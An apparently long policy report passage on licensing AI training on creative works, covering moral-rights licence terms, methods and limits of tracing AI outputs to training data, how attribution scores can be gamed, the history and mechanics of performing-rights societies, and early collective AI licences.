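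Bambauer and Woods find the same attitude in the rules on authorship. When an employee creates a work as part of her job, American law treats the employer as the author, so the employee has no authorship on which to base a moral right. They advise reformers to argue in terms of money instead of personality, and to use trademark law instead of copyright.

Their history is good evidence that Congress will not adopt general moral rights soon. It is weaker evidence that Congress will reject narrow bills on voices and faces, which have famous supporters and an obvious commercial argument. Their advice to talk about money suits Hanuka, who can point to lost sales, but it does not help the photographer whose only objection is to contributing to surveillance.

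Some creative workers have gained protections through contracts that legislation has not given them. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, the screenwriters' and actors' unions won agreements that included some protection for credit and for the integrity of their members' work. The unions had bargaining power because the studios needed their members to make films, whereas an illustrator whose drawings are already online has much less.

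### Moral rights as licence terms

Moral rights are a poor tool for stopping ordinary training, but the terms of a licence could protect the interests behind them. A credit clause could require the developer to keep authors' names with their files and to name the author whenever an output reproduces a recognisable part of her work. Such a clause would have covered the two songs that ChatGPT credited to the bands. The clause should also let an author remove her name from an altered version, since a garbled lyric that is correctly credited may be worse for a songwriter than an uncredited one.

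A purpose clause could exclude uses such as racist propaganda or face recognition by the police, without requiring the author to prove harm to her honour. The developer would have to impose the same restrictions on companies that train its model further. The restrictions would be hard to enforce once the developer had published the model's weights, but the author would at least have agreed to a defined set of uses.

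Moral rights make their most distinctive contribution when authors have sold their work, as with the illustrator's picture book, because authors keep these rights unless they have waived them. A licence based on this principle would need the publisher's permission for the copying and the illustrator's agreement on how she is credited and which purposes are excluded.

GEMA has shown that asking both is possible, at least for a few well-known songs. Before the OpenAI case, it signed special agreements with the lyricists and their publishers, which also authorised it to assert the lyricists' personal rights. It made similar agreements about AI uses with composers and publishers for the Suno case, and Munich Regional Court I records that a son signed for the late songwriter Fred Jay. Collecting such signatures for millions of works would be slow and expensive. A collecting society could instead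 include standard terms on crediting authors and excluded purposes in its membership contract, and let authors choose stricter terms.

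## Can an AI output be traced to the works behind it?

A licence can require credit on outputs, or a royalty whenever a work influences an output, but someone then has to identify the works involved. People use "attribution" to mean four different ways of doing this.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the training set | The developer used the work | Whether the work affected a particular output |
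| Citing a retrieved source | The system fetched the page for this answer | Whether the answer depends on the page |
| Measuring similarity | The output resembles the work | Whether the resemblance comes from that work |
| Estimating causal influence | How the output would differ if the model had never trained on the work | How accurate the estimate is |

### Lists, citations and resemblance

A complete list of training works would let a songwriter show that a developer had used her song, which may be enough to claim a share of a general payment for training. The EU requires a much less detailed summary.

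A chatbot that searches the web can link to the pages it fetched. *Generative AI and intellectual property* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and concluded that retrieval makes outputs more transparent but remains prone to misattribution. For example, a chatbot might fetch an article, answer from patterns it learned in training and link to the article anyway. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to make such citations more accurate. The model ends each answer with a line naming the information it relied on. The researchers measure whether that information influenced the answer, correct the line where necessary and train the model on the corrected versions.

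Some music generators allow a similar record. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Korean company Neutune that generates instrument parts from recordings the user supplies, and logs each recording. To check that the recordings affect the output, the researchers swapped one for another and generated the part again. The part's similarity in timbre to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89. On the same scale, unrelated clips score 0.66 and a part typically scores 0.92 against its own source. A log like this can't cover songs the model was trained on, and a user who only types "sad piano ballad" supplies no recording to log.

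Similarity measures need no access to the model, but they often miss the source. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) made 648 versions of three music models, each trained further on one to six clips, so they knew where the outputs came from. They used standard audio software to look for those clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. On average, the ten closest matches included 47% of the source clips when the clips shared an instrument, 31% when they shared a musician and 10% when they shared a genre. Results were worse with six source clips than with three. Commercial models learn from far more music, so finding the sources of their outputs is probably harder.

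### Leave-one-out and influence functions

The causal question is what a model would have produced if it had never trained on a particular song. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the song and compare the two versions, which researchers call leave-one-out. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, define a song's score for an output as:

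score = L(output, θ₋ᵢ) − L(output, θ)

θ stands for the weights of the model trained on everything, and θ₋ᵢ for the weights of a model trained without song i. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the output. If the loss is 2.0 with the song and 2.3 without it, the song scores 0.3. A negative score means the song made the output less likely.

Choi and colleagues' model was trained on 115,000 tracks, so scoring all of them this way would take 115,000 more training runs. The results would also be noisy, because training involves random choices, and two runs that leave out the same song produce slightly different models.

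Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the usual formula:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

In this formula, d is a training work and q is the output. ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the training work, a list with one number per weight showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(q) is the same list for the output, and the ᵀ turns it from a column into a row so that the two can be multiplied. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(d) by the inverse of this table, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far the work moved the weights.

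The influence is high if the weight changes that help the model fit the training work also help it predict the output. In a model with a single weight, each term is a number, so gradients of 2 and 3 and a Hessian of 6 give an influence of 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. Dividing this by the number of training works approximates the leave-one-out score, so with 1,000 songs, removing this one should raise the loss on the output by about 0.001.

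The approximation assumes that training has settled where the loss is lowest and that removing one work moves the weights only slightly. Large models do not reliably meet either condition. The Hessian for a model with 4 billion weights would also have 16 quintillion entries. Practical methods such as TRAK, LoGra and EK-FAC therefore compress the gradients, approximate the Hessian, or do both.

### A three-song example

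Leave-one-out has a more basic problem with works that resemble each other. Suppose that songs A and B are near-identical recordings of the same tune, and song C is different. An evaluator trains models on each combination and rates how well they can produce a particular output:

- A alone or B alone: 60
- A and B together: 62
- C alone: 30
- C with either A or B: 90
- all three: 92
- none: 0

Removing either A or B alone lowers the rating only from 92 to 90, because each song can stand in for the other, so each scores 2. Removing C lowers the rating to 62, so C scores 30. But removing both A and B would lower it to 30, so the tune they share matters more than C. If a society divided €92 in proportion to the leave-one-out scores, C's owner would receive about €81 and the owners of A and B about €5.40 each.

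The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging a song's contribution over every order in which the songs could join the training set:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ plus i) − v(Sᵢ)]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of song i, and n is the number of songs. Sᵢ is the set of songs that come before i in a given order, v is the rating of a model trained on a set, and Σ adds up the results for all n! orders. Three songs have six orders.

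| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 31 | 31 | 30 |

The Shapley values add up to 92, so the society could pay €31, €31 and €30 with nothing left over.

The drawback is the amount of computation. *ANML* (2026) notes that an exact calculation for n items requires on the order of 2ⁿ model evaluations. That is 8 evaluations for three songs and over 4 million for 22 artists, even if each artist's whole catalogue counts as one item.

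### Tests on language, image and music models

Yu and colleagues tested attribution on Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it further on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. TRAK found about 90% of the source documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. A songwriter with many cover versions could suffer in a similar way, though the cause here is not quite the same as in the three-song example.

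Part of the problem is that standard gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, that token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99% confidence barely counts. The researchers removed this factor and scored each document only on its most relevant tokens. Together, the two changes raised the share of sources found in their tests by 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also improved results, by up to 4.9 times, on a separate benchmark that checked them by retraining.

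Tests on image models have had some success with groups of works. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of all the pictures in one artistic style. It compared its estimates with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned without each style, and its method did better than gradient-based and similarity-based ones. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) ran a related check on individual pictures by retraining without the images that a method had ranked highest. Matching captions alone worked better than chance but not well enough.

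A developer can also plan for attribution from the start. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) proposes image models built with a separate part for each source. Removing one part gives exactly the model that would have resulted without that source. Like the SISA design for unlearning, this approach doesn't help with existing models.

Choi and colleagues at Sony use a shortcut for music. They make the model unlearn the generated song, then check which training tracks it predicts less well. Unlearning takes about 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and checking all 115,000 tracks takes another five hours on eight H100s. That is roughly 40 chip-hours per output, so a popular service might do this for a sample of songs but hardly for every one.

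The evidence that the shortcut works is limited. When the researchers made the model unlearn a track from its training set, that track ranked first, as it should. They did not compare their scores for generated songs with the results of full retraining. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) criticises existing methods of this kind for their approximations, sensitivity to settings and simplistic scoring.

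When researchers have retrained music models to check attribution scores, the agreement has been weak. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) reports results for four attribution methods on a model that generates piano music. The benchmark correlates each method's predictions with the behaviour of models retrained on random parts of the data, and a correlation of 1 would be perfect. TRAK reached 0.32 and the other three methods between 0.09 and 0.15.

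Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, found another difficulty in four music models with 0.4 to 3.3 billion parameters. Some training clips had high influence scores for almost every output, whatever the user had asked for. To test this influence, the researchers deleted the 3,000 highest-scoring clips, a tenth of the data, and retrained the models. This made the models worse at predicting outputs in general than deleting the same number of random clips did, so the high-scoring clips did matter. But a royalty based on the raw scores would pay their owners for nearly every song generated. Han and colleagues suggest that this shared influence better supports a general payment for training than a royalty on a particular output.

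### The Parliament's briefing and the case for royalties

In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing published by the European Parliament in July 2025, Axel Brando of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes a "traceability gap" between training works and outputs. Training processes works in random batches, each weight blends the effects of many works, and no part of the model records where anything came from. Brando considers influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output, a proof of concept that is not ready for the largest models.

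Companies have been more optimistic. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* quotes a Sony AI blog post in which the company's researchers say they believe attribution "can still be determined" when an unlicensed model generates a song. But Sony's method needs the model's weights and training data, which an unlicensed developer has little reason to hand over. Complete Music Update (2026) found a fairly big gap between a newspaper headline about the technology and what Sony's paper demonstrates. The Swedish collecting society STIM has nevertheless made attribution software part of its AI licence.

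Brando and the companies disagree less than this suggests. He calls the gap a technical problem that research can solve, and rejects it as an excuse for not paying creators. He suggests either dividing a pool of money among the works in a dataset or weighting payments by each work's estimated contribution. They mainly disagree about whether the estimates are good enough yet to weight payments.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested this directly. They trained the music generator Stable Audio Open on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one artist each time. They compared the real effect on 200 generated outputs with the scores from two attribution methods, and summarised the match for each artist as:

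I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

Here a* is the artist's true contribution, â is the score, Cov measures how much the two move together, and Var measures how much the score varies. I is the average rise in the true contribution when the score rises by one unit. If the errors are purely random, I lies between 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

Zhang and colleagues derive a royalty rate of I/α, where I reflects how strong the signal in the scores is relative to the noise, and α measures how much the artist dislikes an unpredictable income. For the typical artist in the test, the signal was only about a twentieth as strong as the noise, so I was about 0.05. With an α of 2, she would receive a royalty of about 2.4% of the revenue that the scores assign to her, and a fixed fee would make up most of her pay. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to work better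 than a fixed fee. Closing half the gap between current scores and perfect ones would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

The formula is based on the assumption that payments ought to follow contributions. Zhang and colleagues also show that a platform that cared only about profit would choose a fixed fee however good the scores were, because artists want compensation for the risk of royalties. Better attribution would therefore make royalties more accurate, but AI companies might still not be persuaded to pay them.

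### How people could game the scores

If a collecting society paid the owners of songs that resemble AI outputs, someone could generate a thousand tracks with a popular AI tool, register them as her own and collect payment whenever the tool produced something similar. She could also upload slight variations of a hit. A similarity score doesn't show which song came first or whether the developer trained on the registered song. The society could restrict payment to works in the training set and group near-duplicates together, but it would need the developer's records.

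But the Shapley value can reward copying. In the three-song example, A would have earned 60 if its near-copy, B, had never existed. With B included, the owners of A and B get 31 each. Owners can sometimes also gain by copying their own songs. If only A and C existed and either could fully replace the other, each would earn half the money. If A's owner then added a duplicate of A, she would own two of three interchangeable songs and earn two thirds.

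When scores are noisy, people can also earn more by splitting up their work. Suppose a worthless song has an even chance of scoring 1 or −1. If the society treats negative scores as zero, the song earns 0.5 on average, and ten such songs earn 5. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) proves a similar result for royalties on contributions to open research challenges, and shows that counting negative scores in full removes the bias. But that would mean deducting royalties for songs that supposedly made the model worse, which few creators would welcome.

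AI companies can manipulate the scores as well. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books, 15 of which had authors who were to be paid. They then trained it further on those 15 books while making it partly unlearn the other five, which required no payment. The paid authors' share of the money fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, even though an AI judge identified the source books from the model's writing more often than before. The manipulation works because gradients shrink for material a model has learned well, so the correction that Yu and colleagues propose might reduce it.

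The manipulated model did get worse in one respect, as its accuracy at predicting the next token in the authors' books dropped from 68% to 48%. Few companies would accept that loss to save on royalties. Extra training on the authors' books alone cut their share by only 7% to 9%, but it also reduced accuracy less. Companies do this kind of training anyway, so it would be hard to prove that they meant to pay less. An independent auditor would not solve the problem, because the experiment already assumed one with access to the real model and data.

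### Which uses the methods can support

Tracing is most dependable for proving copying, since that doesn't require an estimate of influence. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the court could compare ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics. Software can search a large catalogue for possible copies, but people still need to check what it finds. In Kim and colleagues' test of the Neutune system, one general audio tool flagged 31 matches in the training recordings, and listeners judged all of them unrelated. A tool designed to recognise different versions of the same song did much better, though listeners still judged 13 of its 34 matches unrelated.

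Naming authors on an output is reasonable when the output reproduces a recognisable part of their work, or when a log shows that the user supplied the work. Influence scores are not accurate enough to justify naming anyone. Labels based on them would often credit the wrong authors, some of whom could object to having their names on work they had nothing to do with.

Attribution can help to divide a pool only very roughly. Scores for whole catalogues are more practical than scores for single songs. Averaging them over thousands of outputs would cancel some of the random error but would not correct a method that is consistently wrong about an artist. For six of the 22 artists in Zhang and colleagues' test, higher EK-FAC scores went with lower true contributions. A society that wants to use influence scores now could pay most of the pool for inclusion in the training set and use the scores to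 divide only the small remainder. It would first group duplicates and publish its method so that members could challenge the results.

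## How do performing-rights societies license music and pay its writers?

Music societies charge for a whole repertoire and divide the money by counting, sometimes roughly, what people play. They have never tried to measure how much a song adds to a bar's takings. Composers started pooling their rights because they could not bargain with each user separately. A songwriter would have to find every radio station, bar and hairdresser that played her song, agree a price with each and check that it paid. A station that broadcasts hundreds of songs a day would have to find and bargain with the writers of each one. Gervais and Finlay (2026) note in *Collective Management*, a paper published by an American licensing body, that such talks can cost far more than the licence is worth, so people either give up on the use or go ahead without paying.

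### From a Paris café to ASCAP

The usual founding story is set in Les Ambassadeurs, a Paris café with live music. According to *The History of Collective Management* (2020) from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, Ernest Bourget heard his own songs there in 1847 and was angry that nobody had asked his permission. Sacem Luxembourg's *Our Mission* adds that he refused to pay his bill because the owner had not paid for the songs.

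Albinsson (2014), in *A Costly Glass of Water*, checked the story against court records and newspapers and found a different quarrel. On 7 May 1847 another establishment, the Café Morel, refused to serve Bourget a glass of sugar water because it sold only more profitable drinks in the evenings. Bourget, who wrote lyrics and comic scenes, sent a letter the next day forbidding the café's singers to perform his work. He then sued Morel and Madame Varin, the owner of Les Ambassadeurs, asking the court either to ban the performances or to make the owners pay ten francs for each. They replied that the singers chose their own songs and that the performances were good publicity for him.

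The court barred Morel from using the songs. Singers still performed them at both cafés the following summer, and somebody wrote down the titles. In 1848 the court ordered each owner to pay Bourget 300 francs. Morel appealed, lost, and in 1849 had to pay another 500, about twice a carter's annual wage. Albinsson thinks the size of the awards mattered as well as the principle, because it showed fees could cover the cost of finding and policing users. He also suspects Bourget went to the café looking for a lawsuit, since most other venues already paid him.

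Bourget and his colleagues opened a collecting agency in 1850, and SACEM, the French society of authors, composers and music publishers, replaced it in 1851. Publishers asked to join as soon as they heard of the plan. Many had bought performing rights along with printing rights but had never enforced them, because they could not find out who was singing what. SACEM collected about 14,400 francs in its first full year and reached a million francs in 1885.

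American composers gained a right over public performances for profit in 1897 but had no practical way to enforce it. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained that the users were too numerous and most performances too fleeting for individual owners to detect. Victor Herbert and a handful of others founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) in 1914. SESAC followed in 1931, and broadcasters set up BMI in 1939. Three more American societies have appeared since 2013, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2025).

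### The writer's mandate

A songwriter who joins a society gives it a mandate to license her performing right. This mandate can take three forms. Under an assignment, the society owns the right. Under an exclusive licence, she still owns it, but only the society can license it to others. Under a non-exclusive licence, she and the society can both license it. An exclusive mandate strengthens the society's position against broadcasters but prevents the songwriter from making her own deal with one.

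The European Union's 2014 directive on collective management permits all three forms. It requires the writer's specific, documented consent for each right or category of rights she hands over, and still lets her license non-commercial uses herself. A society therefore cannot assume that an old mandate for radio and concerts also covers a new kind of use.

In the United States, a court order allows ASCAP to take only non-exclusive rights. The U.S. Department of Justice regards this as a check on ASCAP's bargaining power, because a broadcaster that dislikes ASCAP's price can approach the writer directly. In 2016 the department accused ASCAP of violating the order. The settlement concerned about 150 exclusive agreements, and ASCAP had either cancelled their exclusivity or let them expire.

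Few writers seem to license their works directly on a large scale. According to Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement*, ASCAP's payment service for members who license directly handled $37 million in 2025, less than 3% of the $1.304 billion that ASCAP had available to distribute from American performances.

### The blanket licence and its price

The society combines its members' mandates into a blanket licence. A radio station that buys one can play any song in the repertoire as often as it likes during the contract, without looking up each song's owner first.

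Broadcasters usually pay a share of their revenue. BMI's rate for American commercial radio is 2.20% from 2026 to 2029, so a station with $1 million of revenue subject to the fee would owe $22,000. Bars, shops and restaurants typically pay a flat fee, often based on the size of the premises.

In both cases, playing one more song costs the user nothing extra. This suits a station that plays music all day better than one that mostly broadcasts talk. ASCAP must therefore also offer broadcasters a per-programme licence, under which they pay only for programmes containing its music.

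Collective licences can set different prices for different works. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, who work for the international federation of text and image societies, give an example in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (2025). The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States takes non-exclusive mandates and sometimes lets rightholders set the price of each work. This gives owners more control, but it suits a company copying a known article better than a station that does not know what it will play next week.

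### Counting the plays

To divide the fees, the society needs to know which songs its licensees used. It can count every play or take a sample. A full count is easiest where computers already keep a record, as on a streaming service.

Sampling is less accurate for obscure songs than for popular ones, even when it is unbiased. Suppose a society records one play in ten at random and multiplies the result by ten. A song with 20,000 plays will appear about 2,000 times, and the estimate will usually be within about 4% of the truth. A song with ten plays has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing at all, in which case its writer receives nothing. If it appears once, the estimate is exactly right, and if it appears twice, she receives double what she should. These errors tend to cancel out over many songs and years, but they may not for a writer with one minor song.

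Royalties from small venues are even harder to match to the music played there. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Letter on Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025) summarises more than 5,000 comments from songwriters, societies and music users. ASCAP reported that it leaves performances at smaller bars and clubs out of its survey because gathering the data would cost too much relative to the fees. BMI divides the money from such businesses according to what its other licensees play, so fees from a bar that hires local jazz bands may go to the writers of radio hits.

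A trade association of independent venues told the Office that performers had written 94% of the songs they played in small venues, and that many of these performers belonged to no society. The study behind that figure is unpublished, and venues have an interest in lower fees, but the societies acknowledge relying on substitute data. They argue that the cost of better counting would come out of writers' royalties. Some societies let members report their own concerts, which cheaply supplies some of the missing data.

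### From the licence pool to one writer's cheque

The following example uses BMI's radio rate and a 10% deduction for costs, which is the overhead ASCAP reports, according to MusicRow's *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.945 Billion in Revenue* (2026). The other figures are invented. Suppose that in one year 500 radio stations earn a total of $1 billion and play the society's songs 33 million times. One song, written by two people, accounts for 20,000 of those plays. The society pays the same amount for every play, half to the writers and half to their publisher.

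| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fees | 2.20% of $1 billion | $22 million |
| Money left after costs | $22 million less 10% | $19.8 million |
| Value of one play | $19.8 million ÷ 33 million | $0.60 |
| The song's earnings | 20,000 × $0.60 | $12,000 |
| Writers' half | $12,000 ÷ 2 | $6,000 |
| Each writer's cheque | $6,000 ÷ 2 | $3,000 |

If the song had been played 200 times, each writer would receive $30. Real societies give more weight to plays on large stations or at busy hours. Each rule moves money from some members to others, because the pool stays the same size.

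Stations abroad may also play the song. Societies in different countries sign representation agreements, under which each licenses the other's repertoire in its own country and sends the money back. Suppose German stations generate $1,000 for the song, the German society keeps 15% for its costs, and the American society keeps 4% of what it receives. That leaves $816, and each writer receives $204 after the same split with the publisher.

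The 4% is close to ASCAP's actual figure. ASCAP received $474 million from abroad in 2025, and Music Week's *ASCAP revenue collections up 6% in 2025* reports that it distributed $455 million for foreign performances. It had about 89% of its revenue from American licences available to distribute. Foreign money looks cheaper to handle only because the societies abroad have already deducted their own costs.

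### What members can still refuse

A member of a performing-rights society usually cannot refuse a particular user. The *Second Amended Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York requires ASCAP to license its entire repertoire to anyone who applies in writing, unless the applicant already owes it undisputed fees. A songwriter who dislikes a restaurant chain therefore cannot have her songs left out of its licence. She may, however, direct ASCAP to restrict a work where this is reasonably necessary to protect it against "indiscriminate performances" or to protect the value of her rights. This exception seems to apply more to overexposure than to objections to a particular customer.

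Members of European societies can withdraw a whole category of rights, but a writer who withdraws her online rights to avoid one website loses her income from all of them. American law gives members less room to withdraw rights selectively, and Warner Chappell, a large music publisher, has asked Congress to let publishers remove works from licences for some kinds of user.

Writers accept this partly because the mandate is narrow. The court order limits ASCAP to public performance rights, apart from distributing royalties on home recording equipment. A company that wants to use the song in a film or an advertisement must also get permission to copy it and combine it with pictures, and the songwriter or her publisher can refuse. Gervais and Finlay think direct bargaining is better for uses like these, including television themes, because each deal is valuable enough to justify the effort.

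Stage musicals also fall outside the usual mandate. SACEM's 1851 charter left them to an older society for dramatic authors, and ASCAP's licence covers only non-dramatic performances. A church with an ordinary music licence therefore needs separate permission to stage *Hamilton*.

A blanket licence does not remove writers' moral rights, which give them another way to block a use of their work where national law recognises those rights. The French songwriters whose "On va s'aimer" was turned into a restaurant jingle could object to the jingle, although they could not have stopped a licensed restaurant from playing the original song.

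Under this workable compromise on consent, writers give up control over routine uses that pay little and keep it over conspicuous ones that might embarrass them. AI training is hard to place in either category. Using one song among millions in a dataset looks routine, but the finished model, unlike a radio play, may produce advertising music that competes with the songwriter's own.

### Consent decrees and rate courts

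A society that represents most of the songs people want to hear can demand high prices, since few stations could survive without its repertoire. The US government sued ASCAP and BMI over this in 1941. Both cases ended in consent decrees, court orders that the parties agree to without a full trial. The court extensively amended ASCAP's decree in 1950 and replaced it with the current version in 2001.

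Under the present order, ASCAP has to treat similar users alike. If ASCAP and a license applicant cannot agree on a fee within 60 days, the applicant can ask a federal court, known in the industry as the rate court, to set a reasonable one. ASCAP normally has to prove that the fee it proposed is reasonable. The applicant may play the music in the meantime, though the court can order an interim payment.

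Under the court's rules, fees that ASCAP negotiates during its first five years of licensing an industry do not count as evidence of what is reasonable later. This rule would be useful in any new market, because early customers may pay too much for fear of a lawsuit, or too little because nobody yet knows what the music is worth to them. Both problems could easily affect the first AI licences.

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. The U.S. Copyright Office's letter reports complaints from music users that newer societies can charge what they like. The committee that negotiates for television stations said that when a fourth society formed from members of the existing ones, stations had to buy a fourth licence for the same music. Songs now often have several writers who belong to different societies, so a station may need a licence from each society. ASCAP answered that repertoires have grown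 and that users now pay the true market value of some rights.

### Broadcast Music v CBS

The television network CBS challenged the blanket licence itself. It argued that thousands of composers who should compete on price were using ASCAP and BMI to set a single fee, and that this was illegal price-fixing. American antitrust law condemns some practices automatically and judges others by their effects on competition. An appeal court held that the blanket licence was one of the practices condemned automatically.

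The Supreme Court disagreed in *Broadcast Music v CBS* (1979). The society sells immediate access to millions of songs and protection against lawsuits, while an individual composer can sell only her own songs. The Court therefore considered the blanket licence to be partly a different product, in which "the whole is truly greater than the sum of its parts". It noted that members could still license their songs individually. The trial judge had found that nothing prevented CBS from approaching them, although it had never tried.

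The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to assess the licence's effects more fully, without declaring the licence lawful. It also accepted that a national network may need a blanket licence much less than a nightclub does, because networks are few and have the resources to negotiate.

An AI developer is more like CBS than a nightclub, because it has lawyers and can make deals directly with the largest publishers and record labels, as several developers already do. But it also wants many more works than a network broadcasts, including works whose owners have only a few. The efficiency argument for a collective licence is therefore strongest for small rightholders, and a society that insisted on including the large catalogues would find it harder to defend its market power.

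### The EU's 2014 directive

While the American decrees mainly protect the people who buy licences, much of the EU directive protects a society's own members. A songwriter can choose a society in any member state, whatever her nationality, and can leave or withdraw some of her rights on no more than six months' notice. The society may delay her departure or withdrawal until the end of its financial year, but it cannot make her join another society first.

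Members meet at least once a year and vote on the general rules for distributing money and deducting costs. The society must keep royalties separate from its own assets in its accounts, and a supervisory body monitors the managers. These rules give writers some influence over how plays are weighted and how much money goes to overhead.

Some writers may have more influence than others, because member states can let societies restrict voting rights by length of membership or earnings, as long as the restrictions are fair and proportionate. The argument for giving successful writers more votes is that they have more money at stake. But they and a writer whose music is played ten times a year have different interests in how the pool is shared out.

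### Unmatched and late money

A society can know that a station played a song but not whom to pay, because titles repeat, spellings vary and co-writers sometimes disagree about their shares. The best recent figures on this problem come from the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), an American body that collects royalties for a different right, the copying of songs by streaming services. According to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026), the MLC matched nearly 84% of the royalties for November 2025 to songs in its database. It collected about $78.1 million that month and distributed $58.6 million.

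The rest is not necessarily lost, since a society can pay later when somebody claims the song. But the MLC could not immediately match about a sixth of the money, even though these figures come from services that record every stream electronically. Matching would probably be much harder for pictures and web pages, which often have no registered title or owner.

Payment can also be slow. According to the European Parliament's summary, the 2014 directive requires societies to distribute money within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected it, unless there are objective reasons for delay. A society whose financial year ends in December can therefore lawfully hold a fee it receives in January 2026 until the end of September 2027, almost 21 months later.

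### Reprobel and VG Wort

Authors and publishers have fought over their shares most openly in the societies that license text. These societies began in the 1970s, when schools wanted to photocopy parts of books legally, and authors and publishers usually run them jointly. Some also collect levies on copying machines to compensate authors for copying that the law allows without their permission.

In 2004, the Belgian society Reprobel asked Hewlett-Packard to pay €49.20 for every multifunction printer it sold. Belgian law split such levies equally between authors and publishers. Hewlett-Packard challenged the levy, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

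In *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that compensation for copying is meant to make up for the harm to those who hold the right to control copying. EU law gave that right to authors and several other groups, such as film producers, but did not list publishers. A member state could not give publishers part of the authors' compensation unless the publishers had to ensure that authors benefited from it, at least indirectly.

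IP-Watch's *Publishers Not Entitled To Compensation Under Reprography Exception, EU High Court Rules* (2015) reports that the federation of text and image societies objected that the ruling contradicted well-established practice. Reprobel replied that countries could still create a separate payment for publishers.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in April 2016. VG Wort, the German society for text, had routinely paid publishers a fixed share of its income, up to half. Martin Vogel, an academic author, sued, and the court held that the society could pay only people who held the relevant rights or claims. VG Wort then had to reclaim money from publishers. Since 2019, Article 16 of the EU's CDSM Directive has allowed member states to give publishers a share of such compensation if an author has transferred or licensed rights to them.

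Both disputes concerned statutory compensation, which publishers could not claim simply because they had always received it. A voluntary licence can specify in advance how the money is divided, and an AI licence that fails to do so would risk the same dispute.

### Where AI training differs

Performing-rights societies work best when they can charge a few payers who each serve a large audience. For example, a society bills a radio station rather than its listeners. AI training easily meets this condition because relatively few companies build the largest models, and they have the money to pay.

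Works in AI training sets are harder to identify than songs. Songwriters register their songs by title with a society because they cannot otherwise get paid, whereas many files in training sets don't name an owner. This would be much less of a problem for a licence limited to registered songs or books than for one covering the whole web, especially if the broader licence also had to pay people who never joined a society.

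Training also has no equivalent of a play, because the copies a developer makes don't show how often a song is useful afterwards. The society could count the works in the dataset, or weight them by length or type, and pay a share for each. It could not pay more for songs that are used more, as it does for radio, because nobody can yet trace outputs to training works reliably enough.

A society licensing AI training would also need a right to inspect the developer's records, much as ASCAP can require music logs from broadcasters that pay by programme. Bourget could win because somebody in the café wrote down the titles, but nobody outside the company can watch a model being trained, and the EU's public summaries of training data do not list individual works.

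The largest gap is legal. The Paris cafés paid because a court ordered them to, and SACEM grew once other venues could expect similar orders. AI developers may owe nothing under the text and data mining exception in Europe or fair use in the United States. A society can still sell a license to a company that wants to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, but the price will depend on how likely the company thinks it is to lose.

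## What AI licences do collecting societies offer today?

Several collecting societies have begun selling AI licences before courts have decided who needs one. Some of these licences let a developer train a model on the society's repertoire. Others only let employees of a business such as a bank or law firm paste a licensed article into a chatbot that another company has already trained.

| Society and licence | Who buys it | What the buyer may do |
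|---|---|---|
| STIM (Sweden), AI licence | AI music services | Train a model and let users generate and distribute music |
| GEMA (Germany), two-component model | Generative AI services | Train on the repertoire and exploit the music the model generates |
| GEMA, PLAI dataset | Makers of AI music tools | Train on recordings that GEMA supplies |
| Copyright Licensing Agency (UK), generative AI training licence | AI developers | Train and fine-tune models, and retrieve text for answers |
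| Copyright Clearance Center (US), AI Systems Training License | AI developers | Train systems for outside customers |
| Copyright Clearance Center, Annual Copyright License with AI rights | Companies | Use works in AI tools inside the company |
| Copyright Agency (Australia), Annual Business Licence | Companies | Let staff put news articles into prompts |

### STIM's music licence

STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched its AI music licence in September 2025. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, the first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make cover versions and AI-generated songs.

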